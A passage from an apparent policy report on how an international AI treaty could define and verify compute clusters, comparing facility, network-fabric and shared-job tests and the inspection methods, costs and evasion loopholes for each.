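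Halls A, B and C fall in this gap or at its edge, since 8,000 H100s draw roughly 8 to 10 MW. The whole campus draws about twice as much and should be easy to see, but Hall C on its own might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

These estimates also assume nobody is trying to hide the facility. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Seismic sensors could pick up the vibration of cooling equipment underground, but inspectors would have to place them near a site they already suspected.

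Sales records are more useful for identifying who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's data, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which concentrates on large ones, gave locations for only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain at most roughly a million chips, a hundred times the 10,000-chip threshold.

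Electricity records can narrow the search. A data centre uses a lot of power steadily, day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Lowering the threshold to 1 MW could leave up to 30,000 data centres to check, as well as large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. The inspector also needs the electricity company's cooperation, and a state could avoid the company's meters by generating power on site.

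Still, the two methods fail for different reasons. A data centre inside an old factory may look ordinary from above but use far too much electricity for a warehouse, while one with its own generators may be recognisable by its cooling plant. Using both methods leaves fewer candidates than using either alone.

### From megawatts to a chip count

Suppose the electricity company reports that a building draws a steady 12 MW. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of about 1 kW per H100, it has 12,000 chips. A more careful estimate separates the power that servers use from the power that goes into cooling and electrical losses:

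chips = metered power ÷ (server power per chip × overhead)

Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, but servers usually draw less than their maximum. A reasonable range is 0.8 to 1.3 kW, with 1 kW as the middle estimate. An overhead of 1.2 means that the building uses 20% more power than its servers do, and a plausible range is 1.1 to 1.4. The results are:

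- Middle estimate: 12,000 kW ÷ (1.0 × 1.2) = 10,000 chips
- Highest: 12,000 kW ÷ (0.8 × 1.1) ≈ 13,600 chips
- Lowest: 12,000 kW ÷ (1.3 × 1.4) ≈ 6,600 chips

The margin of error is about a third in either direction, which is too wide to tell from this reading whether the building is over a threshold of 10,000 chips. Under the same assumptions, a building is below the threshold if it draws less than 8.8 MW and above it if it draws more than 18.2 MW. Anything in between requires a visit. At the middle values, Hall A draws 9.6 MW and Hall D draws 14.4 MW, so both require a visit. Halls A and B together draw 19.2 MW, so the meter reading alone is enough to show that the campus has more than 10,000 chips.

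The calculation assumes that the chips are H100s and that they are running, so it misses any that are switched off. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit precision, but a B200 server uses only about 1.4 times as much power as an H100 server. A site that uses as much power as 10,000 H100s could therefore hold B200s with the computing capacity of about 16,000 H100s.

### Counting inside the building

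Once inspectors have access, they can start with the floor plan, which shows where the boundary runs and which rooms they need to see, and gives a first limit on the number of chips. A hall with 300 racks holds up to 9,600 H100s at four eight-chip servers per rack. If each rack were instead one of Nvidia's 72-chip systems, the hall could hold 21,600 chips, provided the building had the power and cooling for them. Inspectors therefore have to check the model of the machines as well as count the racks.

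Next, inspectors compare the chips with the owner's register. Software can read the serial numbers of thousands of chips within minutes, but it runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could falsify the results. Opening servers by hand is slower but harder to fake, so inspectors would probably open a random sample. Hall A has 1,000 servers. If the owner had secretly removed the chips from 50 of them, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one empty server. If the owner had emptied only three, they would have to open about 630 for the same chance.

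The size threshold therefore determines how thorough the inspectors must be. Fifty servers contain 400 chips, which hardly matter when the limit is 10,000, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the 24 chips in just three servers are enough for an illegal cluster. At a limit that low, it would make more sense to check every server once and then seal the racks or put cameras on the doors than to take a new sample at each visit.

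Owners will want to protect their trade secrets during a visit. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) allow for this through managed access, in which a state proposes restrictions for particular places. The restrictions must not prevent inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. In a data hall, the operator could switch off screens and cover customers' names but would have to leave the racks and serial numbers visible.

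A count is valid only for the day inspectors make it. A commenter on the US export rules warned that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade a computer past the supercomputer threshold after a supplier had checked it. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that exporters did not have to obtain statements from every computer user in China, though they should evaluate whatever they learned in the normal course of business. Treaty inspectors would have to recount often. The IAEA's guidelines call for updated site declarations once a year, and the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a new chip register every 90 days. If the owner of Hall A brought in 4,000 more H100s soon after a visit, the hall's 12,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 24 days, and the owner could remove the extra servers before the next register was due. Between visits, inspectors would have to rely on cameras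 at the loading doors and on the electricity meter, where the new chips would add nearly 5 MW.

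## Chips on one network fabric

Under the fabric test, an inspector counts all the chips connected by fast network links, wherever they are. Cloud companies such as Google and Oracle already group machines in much the same way. Oracle's *compute-cluster* describes a group of machines on a remote direct memory access network, which lets one machine read another's memory with very little delay.

### The network as a graph

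The exact version of the test comes from graph theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with points and the lines between them. An inspector would work through these steps:

1. Draw a point for every server and every switch.
2. Draw a line between two points if a network link above the stated speed joins them.
3. Put two servers in the same group if there is a route between them along the lines, through any number of other points.
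4. Add up the capacity of the chips in each group and compare the total with the size threshold.

Mathematicians call each of these groups a connected component. The switches add no capacity, but they need their own points because most routes between servers pass through them. Step 3 corresponds to the term "transitively connected" in Biden's order. Two servers belong to the same group only if at least one route between them consists entirely of links above the stated speed.

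Suppose the stated speed is 100 Gbit/s and the size threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents. Halls A and B share a fabric and count as one cluster of 16,000 chips. Each channel between Hall C and the campus runs at 400 Gbit/s, so Hall C joins the cluster and brings it to 24,000 chips. Hall D still counts as 12,000 because all its tenants use one fabric. Network E's lines run at only 1 Gbit/s, so it counts as 700 separate groups of 16 chips, each below the threshold.

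### One link, all links, or capacity per chip

Because a chain of links is enough, a single cable can merge two very large groups. Take two halls of 50,000 chips each, with one 400 Gbit/s link between them that the owner uses for backups. The fabric test counts them as one cluster of 100,000, yet each chip's share of the link is tiny:

400 Gbit/s ÷ 50,000 chips = 0.008 Gbit/s = 8 Mbit/s per chip

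A chip in Network E has about eight times as much, and the same test treats Network E as 700 separate clusters.

An owner could also exploit the rule in the other direction by connecting Hall C to the campus with 2,000 channels of 10 Gbit/s instead of fifty of 400 Gbit/s. The total would still be 20,000 Gbit/s, but no single channel would be faster than 100 Gbit/s, so Hall C would drop out of the cluster. The meaning of "link" is also open to argument. Cankaya (2026) explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that one type of 400 Gbit/s connection sends data along eight parallel lanes of 50 Gbit/s each, and a lawyer could argue that each lane is a separate link below the 100 Gbit/s threshold.

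A treaty therefore has to say whether the stated speed applies to one link, to the sum of the links between two groups, or to that sum divided by the number of chips. The measures give very different pictures of the same connections. (For Halls A and B, the table assumes that every chip can reach the other hall at full speed.)

| Connection | Fastest link, Gbit/s | Sum of links, Gbit/s | Sum per chip, Gbit/s |
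|---|---|---|---|
| Hall A to Hall B | 400 | 3,200,000 | 400 |
| Hall C to the campus | 400 | 20,000 | 2.5 |
| Two halls of 50,000 chips with one link | 400 | 400 | 0.008 |
| One site of Network E to the internet | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

Capacity per chip can understate a link's usefulness for training, even though it seems the fairest measure. The chips in a hall can average their gradients first and send only the result to the other hall. For the model with 100 billion parameters in the earlier example, the result is 1.6 trillion bits, whether the hall has 500 chips or 50,000, and it crosses a 400 Gbit/s link in four seconds. If the computation in a training step takes ten seconds, the single link between the two large halls is fast enough, although it gives each chip only 8 Mbit/s. If the computation takes half a second, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. The capacity that training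 needs therefore depends on the size of the model and the length of the step, which a cabling plan doesn't show.

The total bandwidth of the links is a more relevant measure, because it determines how long one exchange of gradients takes. But ordinary traffic also grows with the size of a site. Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 chips serving a model to the public has about 600 Gbit/s of external traffic. If most of this traffic went through a second AI site, the two sites would count as one cluster under a limit of 100 Gbit/s.

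That does little harm when the size threshold is 10,000 chips, because a site with 200,000 is far above it. Scaled down in proportion, a site with just under 10,000 chips would exchange about 30 Gbit/s and still count as separate. The margin could disappear if real traffic is much heavier than the estimate, which covers only the text the model produces. The treaty would also have to add up a site's links to all other AI sites. Otherwise, an owner could connect thirty small sites in pairs and keep the traffic between each pair just below the limit.

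### Link speeds change

A fixed speed threshold would go out of date quickly. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) reports that network bandwidth is doubling roughly every two years, from 400 to 800 Gbit/s and now towards 1,600. *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026), a presentation from the chip maker Broadcom, gives 800 Gbit/s as the current need for a network card and up to 3,200 in future. A speed that only AI clusters reach today could be normal for office servers within a decade, and the test would then merge machines that have nothing to do with AI into one cluster. Raising the threshold every few years would avoid this, but the rule would stop covering older clusters with slower links, even though they could still train the same models.

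Manufacturers can also design chips to stay below a numerical threshold. The American export controls of October 2022 restricted fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* reports that Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed "interconnect bandwidth" from the criteria for restricting chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter, and that officials thought the modified chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In the same month, Biden's order made link speed a condition for counting machines as a cluster.

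A chip designer has less influence over whether a cluster rule applies than over whether a chip rule does, because the owner of the data hall chooses the network. But if the limit were 100 Gbit/s, suppliers would have a good reason to sell network cards with many 99 Gbit/s ports.

### A formula that weighted processors by their links

A rule with a single cut-off counts a chip fully or not at all. American export controls on computers once used a graded measure called composite theoretical performance. The formula appears in *Category 4*, the chapter on computers in the US Commerce Control List, in a version from 2001:

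CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is the theoretical performance of one processor in millions of operations per second (Mtops), and the list runs from the fastest processor to the slowest. Only the fastest counts in full. The coefficient C for each of the others depends on its position in the list and the speed of its connections:

| Position in the list | Coefficient C |
|---|---|
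| 2 to 32 | 0.75 × k |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 × k |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 × k |
| 257 and above | 0.30 × k |

The value of k was the sum of the maximum speeds of all data channels connected to the processor, divided by 20 megabytes per second and capped at 1. Processors that shared memory had a coefficient of 0.75 wherever they stood in the list. Slow channels did not reduce the weight of processors 2 to 12 if those processors were faster than 50 Mtops.

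Take 400 processors of 40 Mtops each, without shared memory. A simple sum gives 16,000 Mtops. With channels of 20 megabytes per second or more, the formula gives:

40 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 192 × 0.45 + 144 × 0.30) ≈ 6,900 Mtops

This is above the control limit of 6,500. Halving the channel speed halves every coefficient and lowers the total to about 3,500. Whether the same processors needed an export licence could therefore depend on how the builder had connected them.

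A graded measure reduces the benefit of staying just below a limit. Slowing a link from 101 to 99 Gbit/s can split a cluster in two under a 100 Gbit/s cut-off, but changes the count by only about 2% under a graded formula. Someone still has to choose the speed at which a chip counts in full. Suppose a treaty weighted Hall C's chips by their share of the line to the campus, 2.5 Gbit/s each. The 8,000 chips would add only 50 to the campus total if full weight required 400 Gbit/s, but all 8,000 if it required 2.5 Gbit/s.

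Drafters could not copy the old formula directly. It depended only on the channels attached to each processor, so a bottleneck further along the route made no difference. All the chips in the two halls of 50,000 would get the highest value of k because of their fast ports, even though only one cable joined the halls. The rule also excluded processors connected by local or wide area networks, or by any link implemented in software. Many AI halls now use Ethernet, the standard technology of local networks, so an owner could argue that such a hall was just a collection of separate servers.

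The old reference speed of 20 megabytes per second (160 Mbit/s) is slower than many home internet connections today, which also shows how quickly these numbers become outdated.

In April 2006, the United States replaced composite theoretical performance with a new measure of computer performance, adjusted peak performance (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, Federal Register, 2006). The change followed an agreement among the states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. BIS defines adjusted peak performance as an adjusted rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. The formula weights processors by type but has no term for the speed of the links between them.

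### Storage, management and unused links

Besides the compute fabric between its chips, an AI hall usually has a storage network and a management network. The storage network connects the servers to the disks that hold training data and saved models. The management network carries instructions and users' requests. Cankaya notes that some operators keep these networks physically apart, while others run storage and management traffic through shared switches.

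If every network counts, two groups of chips with separate compute fabrics become one cluster when they share fast storage. Many unrelated customers' chips in a cloud data hall would then count as one cluster. If storage networks don't count, an owner could train across both groups by having one write its averaged gradients to the shared disks and the other read them. A treaty would be safer if it defined the links by their speed and what they can reach, rather than by the owner's name for them. An owner who wanted two groups to count separately would then have to give them separate storage or a slow connection to shared storage.

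The owner can also leave a cable in place and disable its port. Whether the chips at the two ends still belong to the same cluster depends on whether the test counts links that could be activated or only those that are active. An operator can turn a port back on with one command, so a count of active links would be reliable only while an inspector was watching.

Software partitions raise the same problem. A cloud company can divide one physical fabric into separate networks whose machines cannot exchange data. Software from the company Netris can partition whole racks, or even single chips within a server, according to TechIntelPro's *Netris Extends AI Network Automation to NVIDIA BlueField DPUs* (2026). If such partitions counted as boundaries, Hall D could become 40 small clusters, one for each tenant. The partitions protect tenants from each other because no tenant controls them, but they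 give a treaty party very little assurance because the owner of the hall can remove them.

Optical switches let an operator change how chips are connected without touching a cable. Small mirrors inside the switch direct light from one fibre to another, and the operator can move them with software. Google Cloud uses optical switches in the fabric that joins its blocks of AI machines. An operator with this equipment can reconnect a hall within minutes. An inspector might find three separate groups of 8,000 chips that the operator could join into one group of 24,000 by that evening.

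"Could be connected" needs a limit, because with enough time and money an owner could connect any two chips in the world. One workable limit is to count chips together if the owner could join them above the stated speed using the switches and cables already in place, whatever the current settings. Every optical switch would then count as joining everything plugged into it. This reading is strict on Hall D, but an inspector can check it without trusting the owner's configuration files. An owner who objected could unplug the cables and remove the equipment that joined the groups.

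If the fibre is already in the ground, technicians can put removed equipment back and reconnect halls on one campus within days. The three halls together need only about 12 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The treaty would therefore also need to require notice before anyone installs new links, much like the 14 days' notice for moving chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### Sealed groups of chips

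A treaty could require groups of chips that cannot be joined, rather than rely on repeated checks of whether an owner has joined them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea, called the fixed set. The manufacturer assembles a predefined group of chips, called a pod, that exchange data at full speed with one another but only very slowly with anything outside. A protected hardware component certifies the connections, and the chips stop working if they detect an unauthorised change, such as an extra chip or altered internal software.

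O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which a regulator can raise or lower how many others each chip may communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them. But a cap on each chip's direct partners does not limit the size of the cluster, because chips can be linked in a chain. If every chip may communicate with only two others, 24,000 chips can still form a ring and pass gradients around it. To limit the cluster's size, the cap has to apply to the whole group.

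Both versions have practical problems. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so someone must be able to replace them without being able to add extra ones. Data could also leave a pod through the server's ordinary processor, though more slowly. The most serious weakness is that an owner may need to break the seal on only a few devices, say a dozen instead of thousands. Each pod can average its own gradients, and one compromised device per pod can then pass the result to the other pods.

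The right speed limit for the outside connection is also unclear. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a proposal to keep connections outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second. If that limit applies to each chip, it equals 8 Gbit/s, and the line to Hall C would be legal because it gives each chip only 2.5 Gbit/s. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent the largest training runs while allowing legitimate scientific computing. Ansari rated restrictions built into the chips as speculative and limits imposed by outside network equipment as closer to ready.

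### Testing a bandwidth limit

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports measurements from a small experiment in July 2026. The aim was to let a company run existing models on its chips, which engineers call inference, while preventing it from training new ones. A limit on traffic between servers might achieve this because copies of a model can answer users' requests without exchanging gradients.

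Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers with two of Nvidia's A100 chips each. A single 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link joined the servers. They installed a program on both that recorded how much data crossed the link, and ran several kinds of work:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second, with none in between |
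| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes per second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 megabytes per second on average |
| Generating short videos | Less than 1 megabyte per second |

The models being trained had 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters. For low-communication training, the two servers trained the larger one separately and exchanged updates only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still easy to tell apart from inference traffic.

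One proposal limits traffic between servers to 1 megabyte per second (8 Mbit/s). The link could enforce this limit, or exceeding it could trigger an alert. The proposal adds a second alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, because the monitoring program took a reading only every 15 seconds and an owner could otherwise have sent data between readings.

A hard limit would have made the ordinary run impractical, because sending 10 terabytes at 1 megabyte per second takes about 116 days, compared with less than an hour and a half at the measured speed. The low-communication run would have needed only about 28 hours to send its 100 gigabytes, a slowdown of roughly 20 times if the computation took as long as in the ordinary run. An owner could reduce the slowdown further by exchanging updates less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that training for longer is not a major concern because a reasonable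 limit would slow training by a factor of, for example, 100, but their low-communication run suggests a smaller factor for a model of this size. Larger models would take longer to exchange updates. At 16-bit precision, one set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1 is about 1.34 terabytes, which would take more than 15 days to send.

The limit would have to be higher for bigger machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip system serving DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, more than they allow between their two servers. They assume that each token, a word or part of a word, takes two bytes. Cankaya counts about 250 bytes per token in the format that companies normally use to send answers to customers, and arrives at 96 megabytes per second for a 256-chip unit. The operator could do the formatting on other machines, but the treaty would have to specify where to measure the data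 rate.

Loading a model also breaks the limit. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, which would take about 39 hours to send at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest an exception for rare bursts, or a trusted server that checks the model before sending it to the chips at full speed.

They acknowledge the other weaknesses. The monitoring program runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify its reports, and it covers only the main network card and the connections inside the server. Their four-chip test poorly represents a commercial data centre, where a single copy of a model may run across dozens of chips and several servers. They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and receives rewards for the good ones. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, so its traffic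 may resemble inference traffic. They also did not test methods that adjust only a small part of a model, or uses such as weather simulation. The limit also cannot prevent training that fits inside one group of chips.

A limit of 1 megabyte per second would be far too low to define a cluster. Nearly every server on the internet has a faster connection, including those at all 700 sites of Network E, whose lines carry up to 125 megabytes per second. The limit makes more sense as a condition for an exemption. Chips in the same hall would count together unless the owner accepted an enforced limit on the traffic between them. The owner would then have to prove that the chips were separate, which suits a treaty between rivals better than requiring inspectors to prove that they were connected.

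### What inspectors would examine

An inspector would normally start with the cabling plan, which shows every server, switch and cable and is essentially the graph. The owner drew the plan, so the inspector needs to check it against the equipment in the hall.

Counting switches gives a first check on whether chips share one fabric, since large fabrics need more switches per chip than small ones. Suppose Hall A uses switches with 64 ports of 400 Gbit/s. Two layers of these can connect up to 2,048 chips at full speed, and anything larger needs a third layer. If the 8,000 chips formed one fabric, the hall would need about 625 switches and 24,000 cables. If they formed four separate groups of 2,000, it would need about 380 switches and 16,000 cables. An owner who declares four groups but has 600 switches would need to explain the roughly 220 extra.

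Finding 380 switches would not prove that the groups are separate, because the owner could join them at less than full speed with one more switch. A 64-port switch with sixteen cables to each group would give every group 6,400 Gbit/s to the others, or 3.2 Gbit/s per chip, which is more than the line to Hall C provides. To rule out even a slow connection, inspectors would have to account for every switch and trace the cables that leave each group.

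To assess connections between sites, inspectors could usefully count transceivers, the small devices at the ends of a fibre that turn electrical signals into light and back. Inspectors could learn little about speed from the fibre itself, because an operator can use different colours of light to send dozens of channels through one pair of fibres. The fifty channels to Hall C may therefore need only one or two pairs. Inspectors would have to open the equipment room where the fibres leave the building and record the type and speed of each transceiver.

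The routing configuration shows where the switches are currently set to send data. The switches also count the bytes that pass through each port, and these counts can support an owner's claim that a link has been idle. Both records come from the owner's equipment, but they are harder to falsify consistently than a drawing because a switch and the device at the other end of a cable both record the same traffic. The inspector has to work out the full network from many devices' records because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, network cards and switches receive information only about their direct neighbours. Management software can display the whole cluster, but it is unclear whether inspectors could rely on it without giving the owner an easy way to tamper.

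Inspectors could avoid depending on the owner's records by installing network taps, which copy the traffic on a link without interrupting it. On many optical fibres, a passive tap diverts part of the light to the inspector's equipment. Copper cables don't allow this, so a tap there has to read the electrical signal and send it on. According to Cankaya, adapting taps for copper would be expensive and take at least a year before production could begin.

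The best place for a tap depends on what the inspector wants to know. Cankaya estimates the cost as a share of the whole data centre:

| Position of the taps | Cost | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Where fibres leave the building | Less than 0.01% | All traffic with the outside world |
| Storage network | About 0.3–0.5% | Training data and models that the chips load or save |
| Optical links of the compute fabric | About 0.2–1.5% | Samples of the traffic between groups of chips |

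Taps where the fibres leave the building would help determine whether Hall C belongs with the campus by measuring how much data the sites exchange. The equipment is cheap because relatively few fibres leave a building. The Frankfurt stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic.

A tap between racks in a hall misses data that stays within one rack, and some racks now hold 72 chips joined by copper. Google links its AI chips, called TPUs, in groups of more than 9,000 before their data reaches the network between groups. Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could finish inside such a group without its data crossing a tap on that network. This is a reason for the fabric test to treat each rack or group as one block, always count its chips together, and measure only the links between blocks.

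Copying traffic could also expose secrets, since the data may include customers' requests and the parameters of a valuable model. The tap can instead record the time and a hash of each message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. The owner keeps the contents and must produce them if the inspector later asks about a particular hash. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, proposes taps as the default way to collect evidence, with later checks on random samples in a facility cut off from outside networks. An inspector who only wants to know whether two groups of chips are connected can use the volume of traffic and doesn't need the contents.

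A tap monitors only the link it is installed on. If the owner has laid another fibre out of the building, the taps can miss all the traffic between two sites that exchange gradients all day. Inspectors would still have to search the hall for cables that are not on the plan.

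## Chips jointly running one job

Under the job test, an inspector counts the chips that work together on one workload, wherever they are. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes a version of this test but does not define "workload". The word "job" has at least three plausible meanings, and for some workloads one meaning gives a chip count a thousand times as large as another.

### Three readings of "one job"

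- **Allocation reading:** chips count together if a scheduler has assigned them to the same job at the same moment.
- **Parameter reading:** chips count together if their calculations change the same set of model parameters, including separate copies that the developer later averages.
- **Contribution reading:** chips count together if anything they compute goes into making the same model, including its training data.

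The allocation reading is the easiest to apply, because the scheduler already keeps a list of chips for every job. But the operator decides what to submit as a job. If Halls A, B and C each have their own scheduler, one training run across all three appears as three jobs of 8,000 chips each. Conversely, a customer can reserve 11,000 chips for a month as a single job and then divide them among dozens of unrelated experiments.

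The parameter reading matches how training works, because it counts every chip whose gradients go into the average as part of the cluster, whichever scheduler assigned it. The definition has to mention later averaging because chips in low-communication training exchange updates only occasionally. Otherwise they would stop counting as one cluster after each exchange and count as one again at the next.

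The contribution reading is the widest and has no natural limit. A developer may train on text that another company's model wrote two years earlier, and the chips that produced the text would count towards the new model. A treaty would need a cut-off, such as counting only work done for the run while it is in progress.

### A sweep, a data fleet and a merger

Three cases show how far the readings diverge. In the first, a parameter sweep, a developer trains a thousand small models on 12 chips each and keeps the best. The models are trained with slightly different "parameters", which here means settings such as the size of each correction, not the numbers inside the model. In the second case, 9,000 chips generate practice problems and answers, and 3,000 other chips train a model on them. In the third, Halls A, B and C each train a copy of the same starting model for 12 days without exchanging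 anything, and the owner then averages the three copies once.

| Case | Allocation reading | Parameter reading | Contribution reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep of 1,000 runs | 12 or 12,000, depending on how the developer submits it | 12 | 12,000 if the results shape one later model |
| Data fleet and trainer | 9,000 and 3,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Merger at the end | 8,000 in each hall | 24,000, but only the owner knows until the merger | 24,000 |

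The sweep is the least worrying case. It uses 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total over one day, but only 4.1 × 10^20 of that goes into the model the developer keeps. The sweep mainly helps a later, larger model by showing which settings work well. A treaty can restrict such knowledge directly, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does by banning research into better training methods.

The data fleet matters more, because if only the 3,000 training chips count, a developer can keep three-quarters of the hardware out of the total. In practice, a treaty could distinguish this fleet from an ordinary purchase of data, because in reinforcement learning the fleet usually runs the model being trained, and the trainer has to keep sending it new parameters. The treaty could count chips that run a model during its own training and return the results to the trainer, and exclude chips that produced a dataset with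 a different, finished model. A developer could still generate a lot of data with a finished model, and the run limit would have to cover that.

Merging separately trained copies of a model is hard to distinguish from low-communication training. One developer may average the copies every 500 steps and another only once, and no particular number of exchanges turns separate runs into a joint one. The simplest rule is therefore to count merged copies as one job from the start of training. This rule is hard to apply during training because the owner can decide to merge the copies after the runs have finished.

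The parameter reading handles these cases best if it is extended to chips that run the model during its own training. Halls A, B and C are then one cluster of 24,000 chips while one run uses all three, and the cluster shrinks to 16,000 as soon as Hall C switches to other work. Network E counts as one cluster of 11,200 chips because its 700 sites openly train one model, even though they share no building or fast link. Hall D stays under the 10,000-chip threshold because its largest job uses 600 chips.

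### The argument for counting the run

The case for the job test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A treaty limits computing capacity because of what large training runs can produce.
2. The size of a run depends on which chips take part and how long they work.
3. Buildings and cables matter only because they make it easier or harder for chips to take part.
4. A treaty should therefore count the chips in the run.

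The first premise is incomplete. A state with 12,000 chips could also run many copies of a finished model, and drafters who also fear this need a rule that covers more than training. The second premise is simple arithmetic. The third has become more convincing as developers have learned to train across distant sites, because it is now harder to infer a run's size from its location.

The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. The premises identify the chips that do the harm, but a treaty also has to give the other side some assurance before the harm is done.

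### A cluster that exists only while it works

If a cluster is defined by a shared job, it exists only while that job runs, so there is no cluster to declare before the run or inspect after it. An inspector who visited Halls A, B and C the day before or after a joint run would find them doing unrelated work. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 12 days, so the owner could complete seven between one of the draft agreement's 90-day chip registers and the next.

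Supporters of the job test can reply that owners should declare jobs instead of clusters. The draft already requires approval for some training runs, and a treaty could also require notice of any job that will use more than 10,000 chips. Owners would then have a clear duty, but to catch one who gives no notice, inspectors would have to monitor every group of chips that could run such a job, even groups that never do.

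Koopmanschap and Barten hold that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. They would therefore monitor every combination of chips that exceeds the threshold and is able to run together, regardless of what the chips are running now.

| Holding | Running together | Able to run together |
|---|---|---|
| Halls A, B and C during a joint run | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Halls A, B and C on separate jobs | 8,000 at most | 24,000 |
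| Hall D | 600 | 12,000 |
| Network E | 11,200 | 11,200, plus any other chips that could join over the internet |

The last row shows the problem with counting every chip that could join a shared run. Network E's sites work together over ordinary internet lines, so almost any AI chip in the world could join some run. A treaty could narrow the definition to chips that could together complete a run of a given size within a given time, using equipment already in place. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days takes about 9,750 H100s at 40% utilisation. A network slowed by its links would need more chips, and someone would have to estimate the loss of speed for each network.

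Scher and Thiergart would check ability first, to exclude sites that cannot carry out a large training run, and then check use, to confirm that the remaining sites are not carrying one out. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that users who can prove their chips form only small clusters, with little bandwidth to the outside, might not have to show in detail what they run.

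### Scheduler records

An inspector can use a scheduler's log to find the largest number of chips assigned to one job at any moment. The log normally also gives each job's account. To apply the parameter reading, the inspector also has to find separate jobs that update the same model. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters that developers save regularly so that they can resume after a failure, help with this. If two jobs running at the same time keep loading each other's checkpoints, they are probably parts of one run.

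Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and allocation records as currently deployable evidence, because the companies already record chip-hours, chip types and network layout for their own purposes. The main gap is that each company has records only of its own machines. If Halls A and B belonged to one company and Hall C to another, each company's records would cover only part of the run, and nobody could add the parts together without a common label for the customer or the model.

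Inspectors can also use the records to check total chip-hours. In 30 days, Hall D's 12,000 chips provide 8.64 million chip-hours, more than the 7 million that a run of 10^25 FLOP takes. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time, 432,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At that rate, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 16 months.

A log contains no parameters or training data, but competitors could use it to learn when a developer began a large run and how many chips the run used. Owners could replace customers' names with codes, as long as each customer had the same code at every cloud company.

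Digital signatures can make the records harder to alter. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about a training run that include the type of chip, the start and end times and a checksum of the logs. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but the claim may have been false from the start.

### Why the owner's records need an outside check

The owner controls the machines that produce all these records, so it could log one job on 12,000 chips as forty jobs of 300 chips each. More technical records have the same weakness. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could invent the readings from a chip's built-in sensors, or replay old readings from permitted work while the chip does something else. Better analysis would not help, because the readings themselves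 would be false.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) found a similar problem with statistics about the training process. None of the statistical methods it tested could distinguish honest training records from invented ones that reused genuine statistics. Only repeating some of the computation exposed the invented records.

An outside check uses at least one measurement that the owner cannot edit. If the log lists Hall A as idle overnight but the inspectors' own electricity meter reads 9.6 MW, the log is wrong. Network taps can provide a second measurement. Each added instrument makes it harder to write a false log that agrees with all of them, provided the owner cannot tamper with that instrument.

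### Recognising training by its power use

During each training step, the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients. In a large run this cycle repeats about once a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that Dominion, an American electricity company, recorded such a cycle on its grid, at about 0.4 repetitions per second, and at first mistook it for a stability problem.

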